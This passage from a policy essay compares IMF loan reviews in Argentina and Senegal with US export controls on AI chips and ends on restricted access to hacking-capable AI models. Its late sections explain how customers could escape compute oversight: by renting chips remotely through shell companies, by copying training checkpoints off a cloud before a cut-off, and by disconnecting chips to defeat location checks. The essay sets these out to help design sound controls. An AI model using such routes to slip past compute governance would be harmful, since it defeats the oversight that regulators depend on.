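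The third review has an easier budget target. In September, Morales reported in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (2026) that the target for the 2026 surplus before interest had fallen from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of GDP, and that the central bank was adding to its reserves more slowly. The IMF mission ended on 30 September (APFDigital, *Finalizó la revisión del FMI que dispara un desembolso de 900 millones*, 2026), and staff and the government reached agreement on 27 October (iProfesional, *Reservas, superávit y RIGI, entre los puntos que destacó el FMI*, 2026).

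Two days later, The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026) put the Board's vote in early December. By 3 December the vote had slipped to mid-December, according to Perfil's *El FMI le puso fecha a la aprobación de los US$900 millones* (2026). If the Board approves, Argentina will receive almost $900 million, bringing the total paid to about $16.7 billion.

### Why a large lender hesitates to stop

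The more a borrower owes, the more its lender loses if refusing further payments causes a default. Suppose a lender is deciding whether to pay out the next $5 billion and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of losing everything even if it pays. If the borrower already owes $15 billion, paying puts $20 billion at risk, for an expected loss of $6 billion. Refusing has a higher expected loss only if it raises the chance of default above 40 percent. If the borrower already owes $45 billion, paying has an expected loss of $15 billion, and refusing has a higher one if it raises the chance of default above 33 percent. The borrower can do the same calculation, so as its debt grows, it has less reason to fear the lender's threat to stop paying.

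The figures are invented, and the IMF nearly always gets its money back eventually, because countries usually repay it before other creditors. But IMF staff reasoned similarly in 2018 and 2019. They considered suspending the reviews but expected this to worsen the crisis. The IMF's evaluators wrote that once a loan of this size is under way, the pressure to keep going "can prove overwhelming". They wanted the IMF to decide in advance when it would "pull the plug".

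Olivier Jeanne, Jonathan Ostry and Jeromin Zettelmeyer reached a related conclusion in *A Theory of International Crisis Lending and IMF Conditionality* (2008). In their model, ordinary loan conditions work well as long as a crisis stays within one country. If it would spread, the IMF has a reason to rescue even a government that caused its own trouble, and governments that expect a rescue take fewer precautions. They propose ex-ante qualification, which makes help depend on what a government did before the crisis. I doubt this removes the problem entirely, because a lender that fears contagion will also be tempted to rescue a country that failed to qualify.

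A gatekeeper for AI could get into the same position. If a cloud company has invested billions in a developer, or earns a large share of its revenue from it, cutting off the developer's computing time would also hurt the cloud company. A government that relies on one developer's models for its own work would hesitate for a similar reason. Unlike a cloud company selling to a developer, the IMF does not lend to Argentina to make a profit.

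### How often programmes break down

The IMF often stops paying, so the threat is not empty. Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano found, in *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (1999), that borrowers received less than half of the agreed money in more than a third of the IMF arrangements approved between 1973 and 1997. Some of those countries had recovered early or had never planned to draw the money, so the share of programmes that broke down is smaller.

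In a later IMF study, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2003) avoided part of this difficulty by counting reviews instead of money. They examined programmes approved between 1992 and 2002 and found that more than two-fifths had stopped for good before the last review. Domestic politics best explained which ones failed. Divided governments and strong interest groups made failure more likely, but the number of conditions made little difference.

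Bernhard Reinsberg, Thomas Stubbs and Alexander Kentikelenis disagree about the conditions. In *Unimplementable by Design?* (2022), they used a longer record of interruptions, going back to 1980, and found that programmes with more structural conditions were more likely to break down. On this view, the IMF sometimes asks for more than a government can do, and an interruption is then as much evidence about the programme as about the borrower. The two explanations are hard to separate because the IMF may set the most conditions for the governments it trusts least.

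Argentina's 2018 programme had few structural conditions and still collapsed, which fits the first study better, though it is only one case.

### Whether political friends get softer treatment

The IMF does not treat all borrowers equally when it interrupts loans. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), the political scientist Randall Stone measured how long the IMF withheld money from African countries in the 1990s after their programmes went off track. Enforcement was weaker for countries that received more US aid, voted with their patrons at the United Nations, or belonged to French or British postcolonial institutions. Stone concluded that the programmes did badly partly because rich governments stepped in to protect countries they favoured.

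Such studies are hard to interpret because politically favoured countries may differ from others in other ways. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, avoids much of this problem by looking at temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten countries hold these seats, each for two years, and their votes are worth more to the big powers during that time. Across up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, temporary members received about 30 percent fewer conditions than other borrowers. This is good evidence of bias in the terms of loans, but it doesn't show that favoured countries escape punishment for breaking those terms.

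More recent work has similar findings. In *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques summarised 21 peer-reviewed studies and the IMF's own research, and concluded that countries aligned with Western shareholders were more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions.

Argentina looks like a favoured borrower in 2025 and 2026, because the US, the IMF's largest shareholder, was itself lending to it while it was missing its reserves target. But Argentina was also the IMF's largest debtor, and its budget had improved. Any of these could have led the IMF to be lenient, and we can't tell from the waivers alone which one mattered.

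### What reviews change even when the lender is lenient

A review can influence a borrower without ending in a cut-off. After Argentina missed the reserves target by $10 billion, in January 2026 its central bank began buying dollars every day, and by early May it had bought about $7.5 billion. Net reserves rose by about $4.8 billion. The government based its request for a waiver on these purchases, so it had to show results before the Board would pay. It also needed reserves because large debts were falling due, and might have bought some of those dollars without the IMF.

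Under the 2018 loan, too, the government cut its deficit as promised, despite a recession. The programme still failed, because meeting the targets didn't convince investors.

Reviews also reveal information. During the third review of that loan, staff learned of previously undisclosed public debt worth 10 percent of GDP. The IMF had approved the loan and paid out almost half of it without knowing about this debt. Staff don't always find such debts, as the IMF later discovered in Senegal.

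Stone's earlier book on post-communist countries, *Lending Credibility* (2002), suggests that IMF programmes helped bring down inflation where governments believed the IMF would punish them for breaking the terms, and did less in countries that were important to the US. So I think reviews work to a degree despite the credibility problem, and work better for borrowers that matter less to the lender.

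### The IMF's 2026 review of its conditions

The review that the Board concluded in September 2026 dealt with several of these weaknesses. It covered 132 programmes, according to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) presentation, and the review period included Argentina's first two loans. Its themes were realistic economic adjustment, programme design under uncertainty, getting countries to come to the IMF earlier, whether loans were large enough, and countries that seem to need IMF money indefinitely (IMF (2026)).

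According to the IMF, the review proposes programmes that are more realistic, more flexible when shocks hit and more focused on critical reforms. It also calls for regular comparisons with original targets, which would make it harder to hide a series of lowered targets like Argentina's.

Political bias got less attention in the published themes. At an April 2026 panel described in the Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality*, an audience member asked whether the review would look at even-handedness, complaining that the IMF withheld money from governments that kept subsidies but did nothing when governments missed social spending targets. The IMF's representative invited the questioner to raise the issue in the public consultation, which drew 83 responses.

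The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended contingency plans like those the review backs in 2004, with explicit triggers, after studying Argentina's previous collapse. The IMF left them out in 2018, and in 2021 its evaluators called them imperative for high-risk programmes. A few directors pointed out then that such plans are hard to handle in practice because markets are sensitive to them. If investors learn that the IMF will stop paying when reserves fall below a certain level, they may sell as that level approaches and cause the crisis that the plan is meant to prepare for.

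A chip seller or cloud company would risk less by publishing its triggers, since a customer's computing supply can't suffer a run in the same way. But a customer that saw the trigger coming could use as much computing time as possible beforehand. The supplier could limit this by capping each customer's use per period, but it would have to agree the cap at the start, before it had much to lose by insisting.

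## Loans granted on false figures: Senegal's unreported debt

The IMF lent to Senegal on the basis of wrong figures, whereas in Argentina it mostly had the right figures but found it hard to act on them. By the end of 2023, the Senegalese government's accounts left out debt worth more than a third of a year's GDP, and the IMF had kept lending to the country and passing its reviews.

The IMF already knew Senegal well when its Board approved a new set of loans worth about $1.8 billion on 26 June 2023. In January 2020 it had agreed a three-year programme with President Macky Sall's government that included regular reviews but no money, and it had lent to Senegal during the pandemic.

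### How the debt came to light

Bassirou Diomaye Faye, an opposition candidate, won the presidential election of March 2024. State finance inspectors then reviewed the accounts from 2019 to March 2024, and in September the new government announced that its predecessor had misstated the debt. According to the IMF (2024), the corrections to the figures mostly concerned investment projects that the old government had financed with foreign loans and borrowing from local banks. An IMF team arrived in Dakar on 9 October, and the IMF suspended the programme that month.

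The new government had an interest in making the old one look bad, so the inspectors' findings needed confirmation. Senegal's Court of Auditors confirmed them in a report of 12 February 2025. The court found incomplete loan records, irregular treasury practices and bank debt outside the budget, according to Afrique XXI's *Senegal’s Hidden Debt and the IMF’s Blind Spots*. The IMF (2025) accepted the court's findings, which raised the recorded deficit for 2019 to 2023 by an average of 5.6 percent of GDP a year.

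The total kept rising. After the international audit firm Forvis Mazars had reconciled the records, the government raised its debt figure again (IMF (2025)).

| Source of the figure | End of 2023 (% of GDP) | End of 2024 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sall government's accounts | 74.4 | – |
| Court of Auditors (2023) and IMF staff (2024), early 2025 | 99.7 | 105.7 |
| After the Forvis Mazars reconciliation, August 2025 | 111.0 | 118.8 |
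| IMF staff, November 2025, whole public sector | – | 132 |

The last row covers more than the central government and includes unpaid bills worth 4 percent of GDP (IMF, 2025), so not all of the final increase was newly discovered borrowing. According to Reuters' *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026), the IMF puts the undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion, and some analysts put it closer to $13 billion.

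IMF officials have given different explanations for the unreported debt. Edward Gemayel, who led the IMF's work on Senegal in 2025, spoke of "a very conscious decision to underestimate the debt stock" (allAfrica's *Senegal*). In September 2026 Majdi Debbich, the IMF's representative in Dakar, blamed "institutional reasons" for the failure to record several loan payments properly (Ka's *Dette cachée*, 2026). Sall has denied wrongdoing.

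### Repay early or get a waiver

Under the IMF's rules on misreporting, it doesn't matter much whether anybody lied. What counts is that the IMF paid because it believed the borrower had met a condition, and the information later proved wrong. The IMF calls such a payment a "noncomplying purchase" and deals with it in stages:

1. Staff come across evidence that the borrower may have missed a condition for a payment it has not yet repaid. The IMF's Managing Director promptly informs the government.
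2. The Managing Director consults the government. If the evidence holds up, the Managing Director notifies the government of the finding and sends the Board a report with a recommendation.
3. If the IMF made the payment no more than four years before the first notice, the Board chooses between two remedies. It can ask for the money back, normally within 30 days, or grant a waiver, which lets the country keep the money and repay it on the usual schedule.
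4. If the country doesn't repay when asked, further payments under its loan stop, and the Managing Director can recommend restricting its use of IMF money.

The Board can grant a waiver on much the same grounds as at an ordinary review, but it must grant one for trivial errors. The IMF has similar rules for its low-interest loans to poorer countries, and Senegal's programme included such loans.

The four-year limit favours a borrower that hides false figures for a long time. If the Managing Director had sent the first notice in December 2024, the Board could have demanded early repayment only of money paid since December 2020. A government that had supplied false figures since 2019 could have kept any money it received before December 2020 until the normal due date.

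Senegal's missing debt was too large to count as minor, so the new government has had to earn a waiver through reforms. In March 2025 Gemayel confirmed that Senegal had to either repay or obtain a waiver, and said that the government was working towards the waiver (The Point). The IMF had already granted a waiver to the Dominican Republic, which had given it wrong figures for its 2003 budget and foreign borrowing. The Board was particularly concerned by the size of the corrections, but it granted the waiver because the government had strengthened its budget policy and its reporting, according to Scoop's *Review of Dominican Republic Noncomplying Purchase*.

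### More than two years without a decision

In August 2025 IMF staff and the government discussed the reforms, including a single debt database, central debt management, tighter control over spending commitments and an audit of unpaid bills. Senegal's leaders had expected the waiver to move forward months earlier (The Sun Malaysia). In October the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, praised their "admirable commitment to transparency" (IMF (2025)), but in November an IMF team left Dakar without agreeing a new loan.

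On 1 September 2026 Senegal and the IMF reached a staff-level agreement on a loan of $2.2 billion over 36 months. The loan requires the government to seek relief from its creditors, which is politically difficult. The finance minister, Cheikh Diba, said the plan was "not a restructuring in the traditional sense". Ousmane Sonko, whom Faye dismissed as prime minister in May and who now presides over parliament, rejects a conventional restructuring and has demanded details (allAfrica's *Senegal and IMF Strike $2.2bn Deal* (2026)).

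The IMF's spokesperson, Julie Kozack, said on 12 November that the Board would need to see a budget in line with the agreement, completed measures to address the misreporting, and financing assurances from Senegal's partners (Camara 2026, *Prêt de 2,2 milliards de dollars*). Six days later, 128 of the 165 members of parliament voted down the part of the 2027 budget that covered revenue, spending limits and borrowing (allAfrica 2026, *Sénégal*). By then, more than two years after the disclosure, the Board had neither granted a waiver nor demanded repayment.

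The IMF took about five years to learn of the false figures, then about a month to suspend payments. The suspension was quick because nobody had to prove intent or settle the final total. But the government that had disclosed the false figures bore the consequences. By March 2025 donors had delayed their support, regional lenders had little more to lend, and Senegal was relying on expensive short-term loans from abroad. The government cut its deficit from 13.4 percent of GDP in 2024 to 6.4 percent in 2025, but Moody's still lowered its credit rating in August 2026.

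Demanding the money back within 30 days would have been harsher still, and a country with debts of 132 percent of GDP might well have defaulted. A repayment demand would also have discouraged future governments from revealing their predecessors' false figures. The weakness of a waiver is that it doesn't penalize the officials responsible for the misreporting, though they have left office and would lose nothing under a repayment demand either. I think the waiver is the better choice here because the IMF depended on someone in Dakar coming forward.

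### Why the reviews missed it

Senegal's own ministries produced the figures. Several ministries and departments managed parts of the debt, which made it easier for a loan to be left out of the figures, by accident or on purpose. The IMF "relies on data provided by country authorities", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal*.

In the IMF's defence, Debbich says it is not an audit firm and tests the data through cross-checks and technical assistance. The IMF's routine checks on central banks were of little use here because the errors were in the government's budget and debt accounts, and Senegal shares its central bank with seven other countries.

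One standard cross-check compares the deficit with the debt. If debt grows much faster than the deficits can explain, the accounts probably omit some spending. In Senegal the old accounts understated both. The corrections added 5.6 percent of GDP to the deficit in each of five years, or 28 percent in all, and the Court of Auditors added 25.3 percent to the debt. These amounts are close, so the false deficits and the false debt would have roughly agreed.

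Checking Senegal's figures against its lenders' records would have been a better test, since lenders also record the loans they make. But the IMF can require information only from its member governments, and banks must keep their clients' business confidential. The IMF could have made an independent audit a condition of the 2023 loans. The examinations by the inspectors, the Court of Auditors and Forvis Mazars took well over a year in all, which is far too slow for a six-monthly review but feasible once per programme.

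The Sall government had reasons to underreport its debt. The IMF may lend only if a country's debt looks sustainable, so Senegal might not have qualified for the 2023 loans had it reported the true figures. Private lenders would also have charged more. Senegal's currency union limits deficits, and the country was already trying to get back under that limit. A borrower has the strongest reason to cheat when its true figure just misses a threshold.

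Critics say the IMF should have noticed. The Bretton Woods Project's *Senegal’s hidden debt sparks questions about IMF’s oversight* (2025) points out that the IMF had been involved in the country since 2019, and calls the missing debt the "tip of the iceberg" because the IMF got other important figures wrong too. The scattered debt offices were a warning sign that staff could see without secret information, but a weak one, because many governments manage their debt badly without hiding any.

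Formal data standards did not expose the false figures either. Senegal signed up to the IMF's data standard in 2017, and signing up is enough to meet the core indicator for data in the Flexible Credit Line's test. The standard mostly covers which statistics a country publishes, and when. Even in September 2026, two years after the scandal broke, an IMF assessment found that Senegal's economic statistics broadly met international standards, although it criticised the coordination, coverage and reliability of the budget data (XOL Africa's *IMF flags gaps in Senegal’s economic statistics* (2026)).

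The IMF had already dealt with unreported debt in Mozambique, where it learned in April 2016 that the government had guaranteed large loans to state-backed companies without telling it. It stopped lending to the country. The loans were part of what became known as the "tuna bond" scandal, and The Citizen's *Senegal's billions in hidden debt, and why it is an IMF headache* puts the secret debt at roughly $3 billion. In 2017 the IMF and the World Bank revised their method for judging poor countries' debts, and from 2018 they paid more attention to which parts of the public sector a country's figures covered. But governments still supplied the figures, and Senegal's misreporting covers the five years that followed.

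### When the test and the review use the same figures

Lenders who use both a test and a review usually hope that one will catch what the other misses. This works only if one can fail when the other doesn't. Suppose 100 unfit borrowers apply, and the test and the review each catch 70 percent of the ones they examine. The test stops 70, the review stops 21 of the remaining 30, and nine get through. Now suppose 20 of the 100 pass both checks by falsifying the figures that both use. About seven of the other 80 also get through, so the total rises to about 27.

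Stricter checks barely help when borrowers falsify the figures being checked. Suppose a lender runs two independent checks, each of which catches 90 percent of unfit borrowers who report honestly. If 100 unfit borrowers all report honestly, about one gets through. If 20 of them falsify their figures well enough to pass both checks, about 21 get through. These numbers are invented, and real cheats sometimes make mistakes that a check can catch. Even so, the lender would gain far more from a second source of information than from a higher pass mark or more frequent reviews.

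The same problem can arise with AI. If a government asks a data-centre owner who uses its chips, first when granting a licence and again a year later, both answers come from the same source. Reviews of an AI company have a similar weakness if the company decides which evidence the reviewers may see.

Some gatekeepers can already check how much a customer used without relying on the customer's word. A company that hosts a model has logs of what customers asked, and a cloud company meters their usage. These records are less helpful for checking purpose, since a customer can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests or describe a training run falsely. A seller that has shipped its chips abroad has no such records unless it arranged for inspections or tracking beforehand.

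Senegal's unreported debt became public because voters elected a rival government, which had strong reason to disclose its predecessor's accounts. Companies rarely hand their records to a rival, so whoever controls access to AI chips and models would have to make access conditional on inspections, or on protection for employees who report false figures, while the applicant still wants something from them.

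## US licences for AI chips: approving data centres in advance

The United States is well placed to demand inspections because foreign buyers often need a US export licence to get the most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues these licences. It first restricted the chips in October 2022 to keep them from helping the armed forces of China and other rivals, and extended the controls to more countries a year later.

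An exporter normally applies for a licence for a particular sale. In October 2024 BIS opened a second route that resembles the Flexible Credit Line. A data-centre company could pass one examination and then receive chips without a new licence each time.

### One examination for a data centre

BIS calls a company it approves in advance a validated end user. It already ran such a programme for companies in China and India, and the 2024 rule created a version for data centres elsewhere. A data centre could apply if exporting advanced chips to its country required a licence, unless the country was under a US arms embargo, as China, Russia and Iran are (Federal Register, 2024).

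A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State examines each applicant. The company lists its current and likely customers and describes any dealings with firms on US blacklists. It explains how it guards its buildings and networks, and how much computing power each of its uses needs. The committee also considers whether the company has obeyed US export law and whether it will accept inspections. The company's own government has to assure the US that the chips will be safe, so a well-run company can be rejected if its government doesn't give that assurance.

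If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter listing what the company may import and on what conditions. For example, the company may have to keep out anyone working for a blacklisted organisation, or limit the computing power it supplies to customers from certain countries. Twice a year, by 15 January and 15 July, the company reports which chips it holds, how it is using them, and who its customers are and what they do. US officials can inspect its records on site.

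The programme therefore combines a qualification test with reviews, much like the IMF's Precautionary and Liquidity Line. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke validated end user status "entirely or in part", whereas the IMF has no formal way to cut access partially. But the regulation sets no expiry date for the status, so a validated end user keeps it until officials decide to act, unlike Colombia, which lost its IMF credit line because nobody renewed it.

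BIS expected the rule to bring only about ten applications, few enough for officials to examine properly. A refusal was meant to do a company little harm, since it could still apply for ordinary licences. The weak point, as with Senegal's debt, is that the company under review itself reports what its customers do with the chips.

### A ceiling for most countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and some of the security requirements for data centres were not due to start until January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

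The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. The law firm Perkins Coie lists each group's members, and *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes how BIS would treat applications from each group.

| Destination | Licence applications |
|---|---|
| 18 US allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | BIS would normally approve |
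| All other countries, including India, Singapore and Poland | BIS would normally approve up to a national ceiling, then refuse |
| Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | BIS would normally refuse |

BIS set the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, which Perkins Coie converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as much, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

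According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count against the national cap. Thirty separate buyers ordering 1,700 chips each would therefore have received 51,000, more than the country's whole allocation. A network of shell companies could have exploited this gap.

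Large companies could apply for one of two kinds of validated status. A company from the US or one of the 18 allies could seek universal status, which would let it put up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country in the middle group. A company from anywhere outside the embargoed group could seek national status, which had its own limits on computing power. Both kinds of applicant needed a credible plan or a proven record of physical, cyber and personnel security, of obeying US export law and of respecting human rights, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the security guidelines.

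The IMF scales its credit lines to each member's quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy, whereas BIS gave India the same basic allocation as Luxembourg.

### Why the US government dropped the rule

The case for the rule started from where companies prefer to build data centres. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for the think tank CSIS, argued that they choose places with cheap power, easy construction and government subsidies, and that some of these places are within Beijing's reach or don't reliably share US priorities. Controls aimed only at China would then push the chips into neighbouring countries, where Chinese companies could obtain them.

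A national ceiling also works better than a test when information is poor. Even if every customer in a country lied to BIS, the licensed chips at risk could not exceed the ceiling. Lending in instalments similarly limits how much IMF money is at risk.

The strongest objection came from foreign governments and the chip industry. Several members of the European Union were in the middle group, alongside countries the US hardly trusts. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, BIS said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions risks. The industry feared losing customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, still argues that America is best served when the world builds its AI data centres on American technology (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The strength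 of the industry's argument depends on whether a foreign rival could supply comparable chips in the same numbers. If none can, a buyer who reaches the ceiling mostly has to wait.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so nobody knows whether the ceilings would have held. The episode shows that a scheme for qualifying whole countries has to withstand anger from the countries it ranks second. The IMF avoids most of that anger by letting countries apply in private.

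BIS didn't formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to decide for themselves how much compliance risk to take while the rule was still on the books. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

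### The rules in December 2026

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule and introduced rules on remote access to chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre now needs a licence to rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The table lists the November rule with older ones that still apply.

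| Who wants the chips | What the US requires |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, Macau and other embargoed countries | A licence |
| Companies with a Chinese parent, anywhere outside the US | A licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer is American and the exporter files reports |
| Buyers in other countries that BIS treats as security or missile risks, including several in the Gulf | A licence, normally |
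| Foreign data centres that rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | A licence, even if the data centre already has its chips |
| Most other buyers abroad | No licence |

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The H200 is a generation behind the best chips. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that American customers have enough supply, that the Chinese buyer show adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the US test the chips. Sales to China are also subject to a 50 percent limit on volume.

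The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the remote-access rule's threshold at 12 million TPP. By Perkins Coie's conversion, this is about 760 chips, or fewer of the faster ones Nvidia has sold since. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. That closes a loophole for training, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly and can't easily be spread over unconnected sites. It does less to limit running a finished model, since a company can answer users' questions from ten unconnected data centres as easily as from one.

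A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already had Chinese customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them, or they "face future export restrictions". The penalty applies to the next shipment of chips. A Chinese company with 60 days left on a training run on 19 November could finish it before the deadline.

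The November rule does not cover data centres inside the US. Its controls apply when somebody exports chips or moves them within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas appears to fall outside them. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations) that companies can also sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the US without a licence.

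The ceilings are gone, and in the five named countries American ownership now replaces an examination. Ownership is quicker to check than security, but it reveals little about a data centre's customers.

### What a seller or a cloud company can see

Chips are easy to count when they leave the factory but hard to track afterwards. Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers and sell them to data-centre owners, who may resell them. Each seller knows its own buyer but has to rely on that buyer's account of where the chips go next. According to McGuire, Huang told the Senate that he couldn't answer for which companies his customers sold chips to.

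A user in Shenzhen can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them remotely. An inspector checking for missing chips would not detect this, because the data centre's papers would be in order and the chips would be where the exporter said they would be. Until November 2026, BIS required no licence for most such rentals.

The new rule expects data centres and exporters to look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A cloud company can search company registers, ask for identity documents and see which bank account pays the bills. These checks work well when a customer uses its own name, but a customer set up to hide its owner will have a clean register entry, because whoever set it up expected checks.

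The company can learn more from metering once the customer starts work. If thousands of chips run at full load for weeks and constantly exchange data, the customer is probably training a large model. The company can't see what the model is for, and customers with trade secrets have good reasons to encrypt their data.

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users. These systems run on the same chips as language models, and Chinese internet companies need both. To apply the exemption, a data centre has to tell the two kinds of work apart. Unless it or BIS can check, it has to accept the customer's description.

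### Megaspeed and the evidence of smuggling

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how easily a company can pass a test based on where it is registered. McGuire recounts its history, relying mainly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the US tightened its rules on selling AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, ownership of Megaspeed moved from a holding company owned by one of its executives to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

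Megaspeed then won a large commitment from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

Under the 2024 examination, Megaspeed would have had to give details of its customers, security plans and record, and would have had trouble doing so. But the programme covered only countries that already needed a licence, so Megaspeed would never have had to apply. The Diffusion Rule would have covered Singapore, where the company is based. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips, which would have used up the country's basic three-year allocation. This suggests that a ceiling on each country's chips would have limited the damage even if nobody had seen through the company's paperwork.

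Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, about nineteen months after certifying it. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One likely source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Newsweek). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In his written statement, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his knowledge,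 Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of doing so.

Huang had every reason to play the problem down, so his admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. Senators pressed him on how many chips went to Megaspeed. McGuire called his answers evasive and thinks this number was the most important thing for the hearings to establish. The case against Megaspeed rests largely on press reports, and US investigators have not finished. McGuire wants them to work with Nvidia and all its customers to trace how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia.

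Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why officials had let the sales happen (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Part of the answer is that the licence requirement did not cover Singapore until November 2026, three years after Megaspeed changed hands.

### Taking computing power away

Refusing to sell a bad customer more chips is the weakest response, because the chips it already has will run for years. If a developer owns 20,000 chips and is waiting for 20,000 more, a training run that would have taken 60 days on all 40,000 will take about 120 days on the 20,000 it has, so the refusal delays the model by two months. Even that delay requires that nobody else sells to the developer, and Megaspeed found other sellers.

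A cloud company can do much more, since ending a contract gets all its chips back at once. But the customer may already have copied its work. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the partly trained model, so that they don't lose weeks of computing to a hardware fault. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough chips can resume training from that point.

Checkpoints are small files, given the effort that goes into producing them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The training software also keeps two running averages for each weight, at perhaps four bytes apiece, which brings the total to about ten terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in a little over two hours.

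The cloud company could refuse to hand over checkpoints stored on its machines, if its contract allowed this. A customer that feared a cut-off would copy each checkpoint elsewhere as soon as it was saved, just as a government worried about its IMF review has reason to draw its loan early. With those copies, a customer whose contract ended on day 60 of a 90-day run could rent the same number of chips from another company and finish in another 30 days, plus the time it takes to move.

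Location checks cover chips that have left the seller. Nvidia told the Senate that it has software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, though Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. In one method of checking location, a trusted computer nearby sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the reply.

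Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer.

The check is hard to fool as long as the key stays secret, but it shows only where the chip is. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese customer is using it. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The seller then learns that something is wrong, but the chip keeps working. The seller can respond only by refusing to sell that buyer more chips, which works better if the buyer wants more.

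Chip makers could go further and build chips that work only with a current licence. Each coded permission would last, say, 90 days, and the chip would slow down or stop if no new one arrived. Access would lapse automatically, as it does under the Flexible Credit Line, so nobody would have to find a smuggled chip or prove what its owner had done.

The lock would also give whoever issues the permissions power over every data centre that uses such chips. Foreign governments objected to being placed in the second group, and they would object more to having hospitals and banks depend on a renewal from Washington every 90 days. A late renewal would hurt honest customers, as the IMF's late review hurt Colombia. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could unlock every chip. Chips sold without the lock would keep running until they wore out.

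Even a perfect lock would stop only the chips. The owner would keep its finished models and its latest training checkpoint, and could move them to any unlocked chips it found. A model's abilities usually improve fastest early in training, so a checkpoint from two-thirds of the way through may already do much of what the finished model could.

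## Approved customers for restricted AI models in 2026

A developer that hosts its model can shut out a customer far more easily than a chip seller can, but it still has to decide whom to let in. That decision became pressing in 2026, when several models turned out to be very good at hacking. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the security staff who would fix it. Because both may type the same request, developers and the US government began to examine customers as well as requests.

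### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public. It had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was intended for defensive work.

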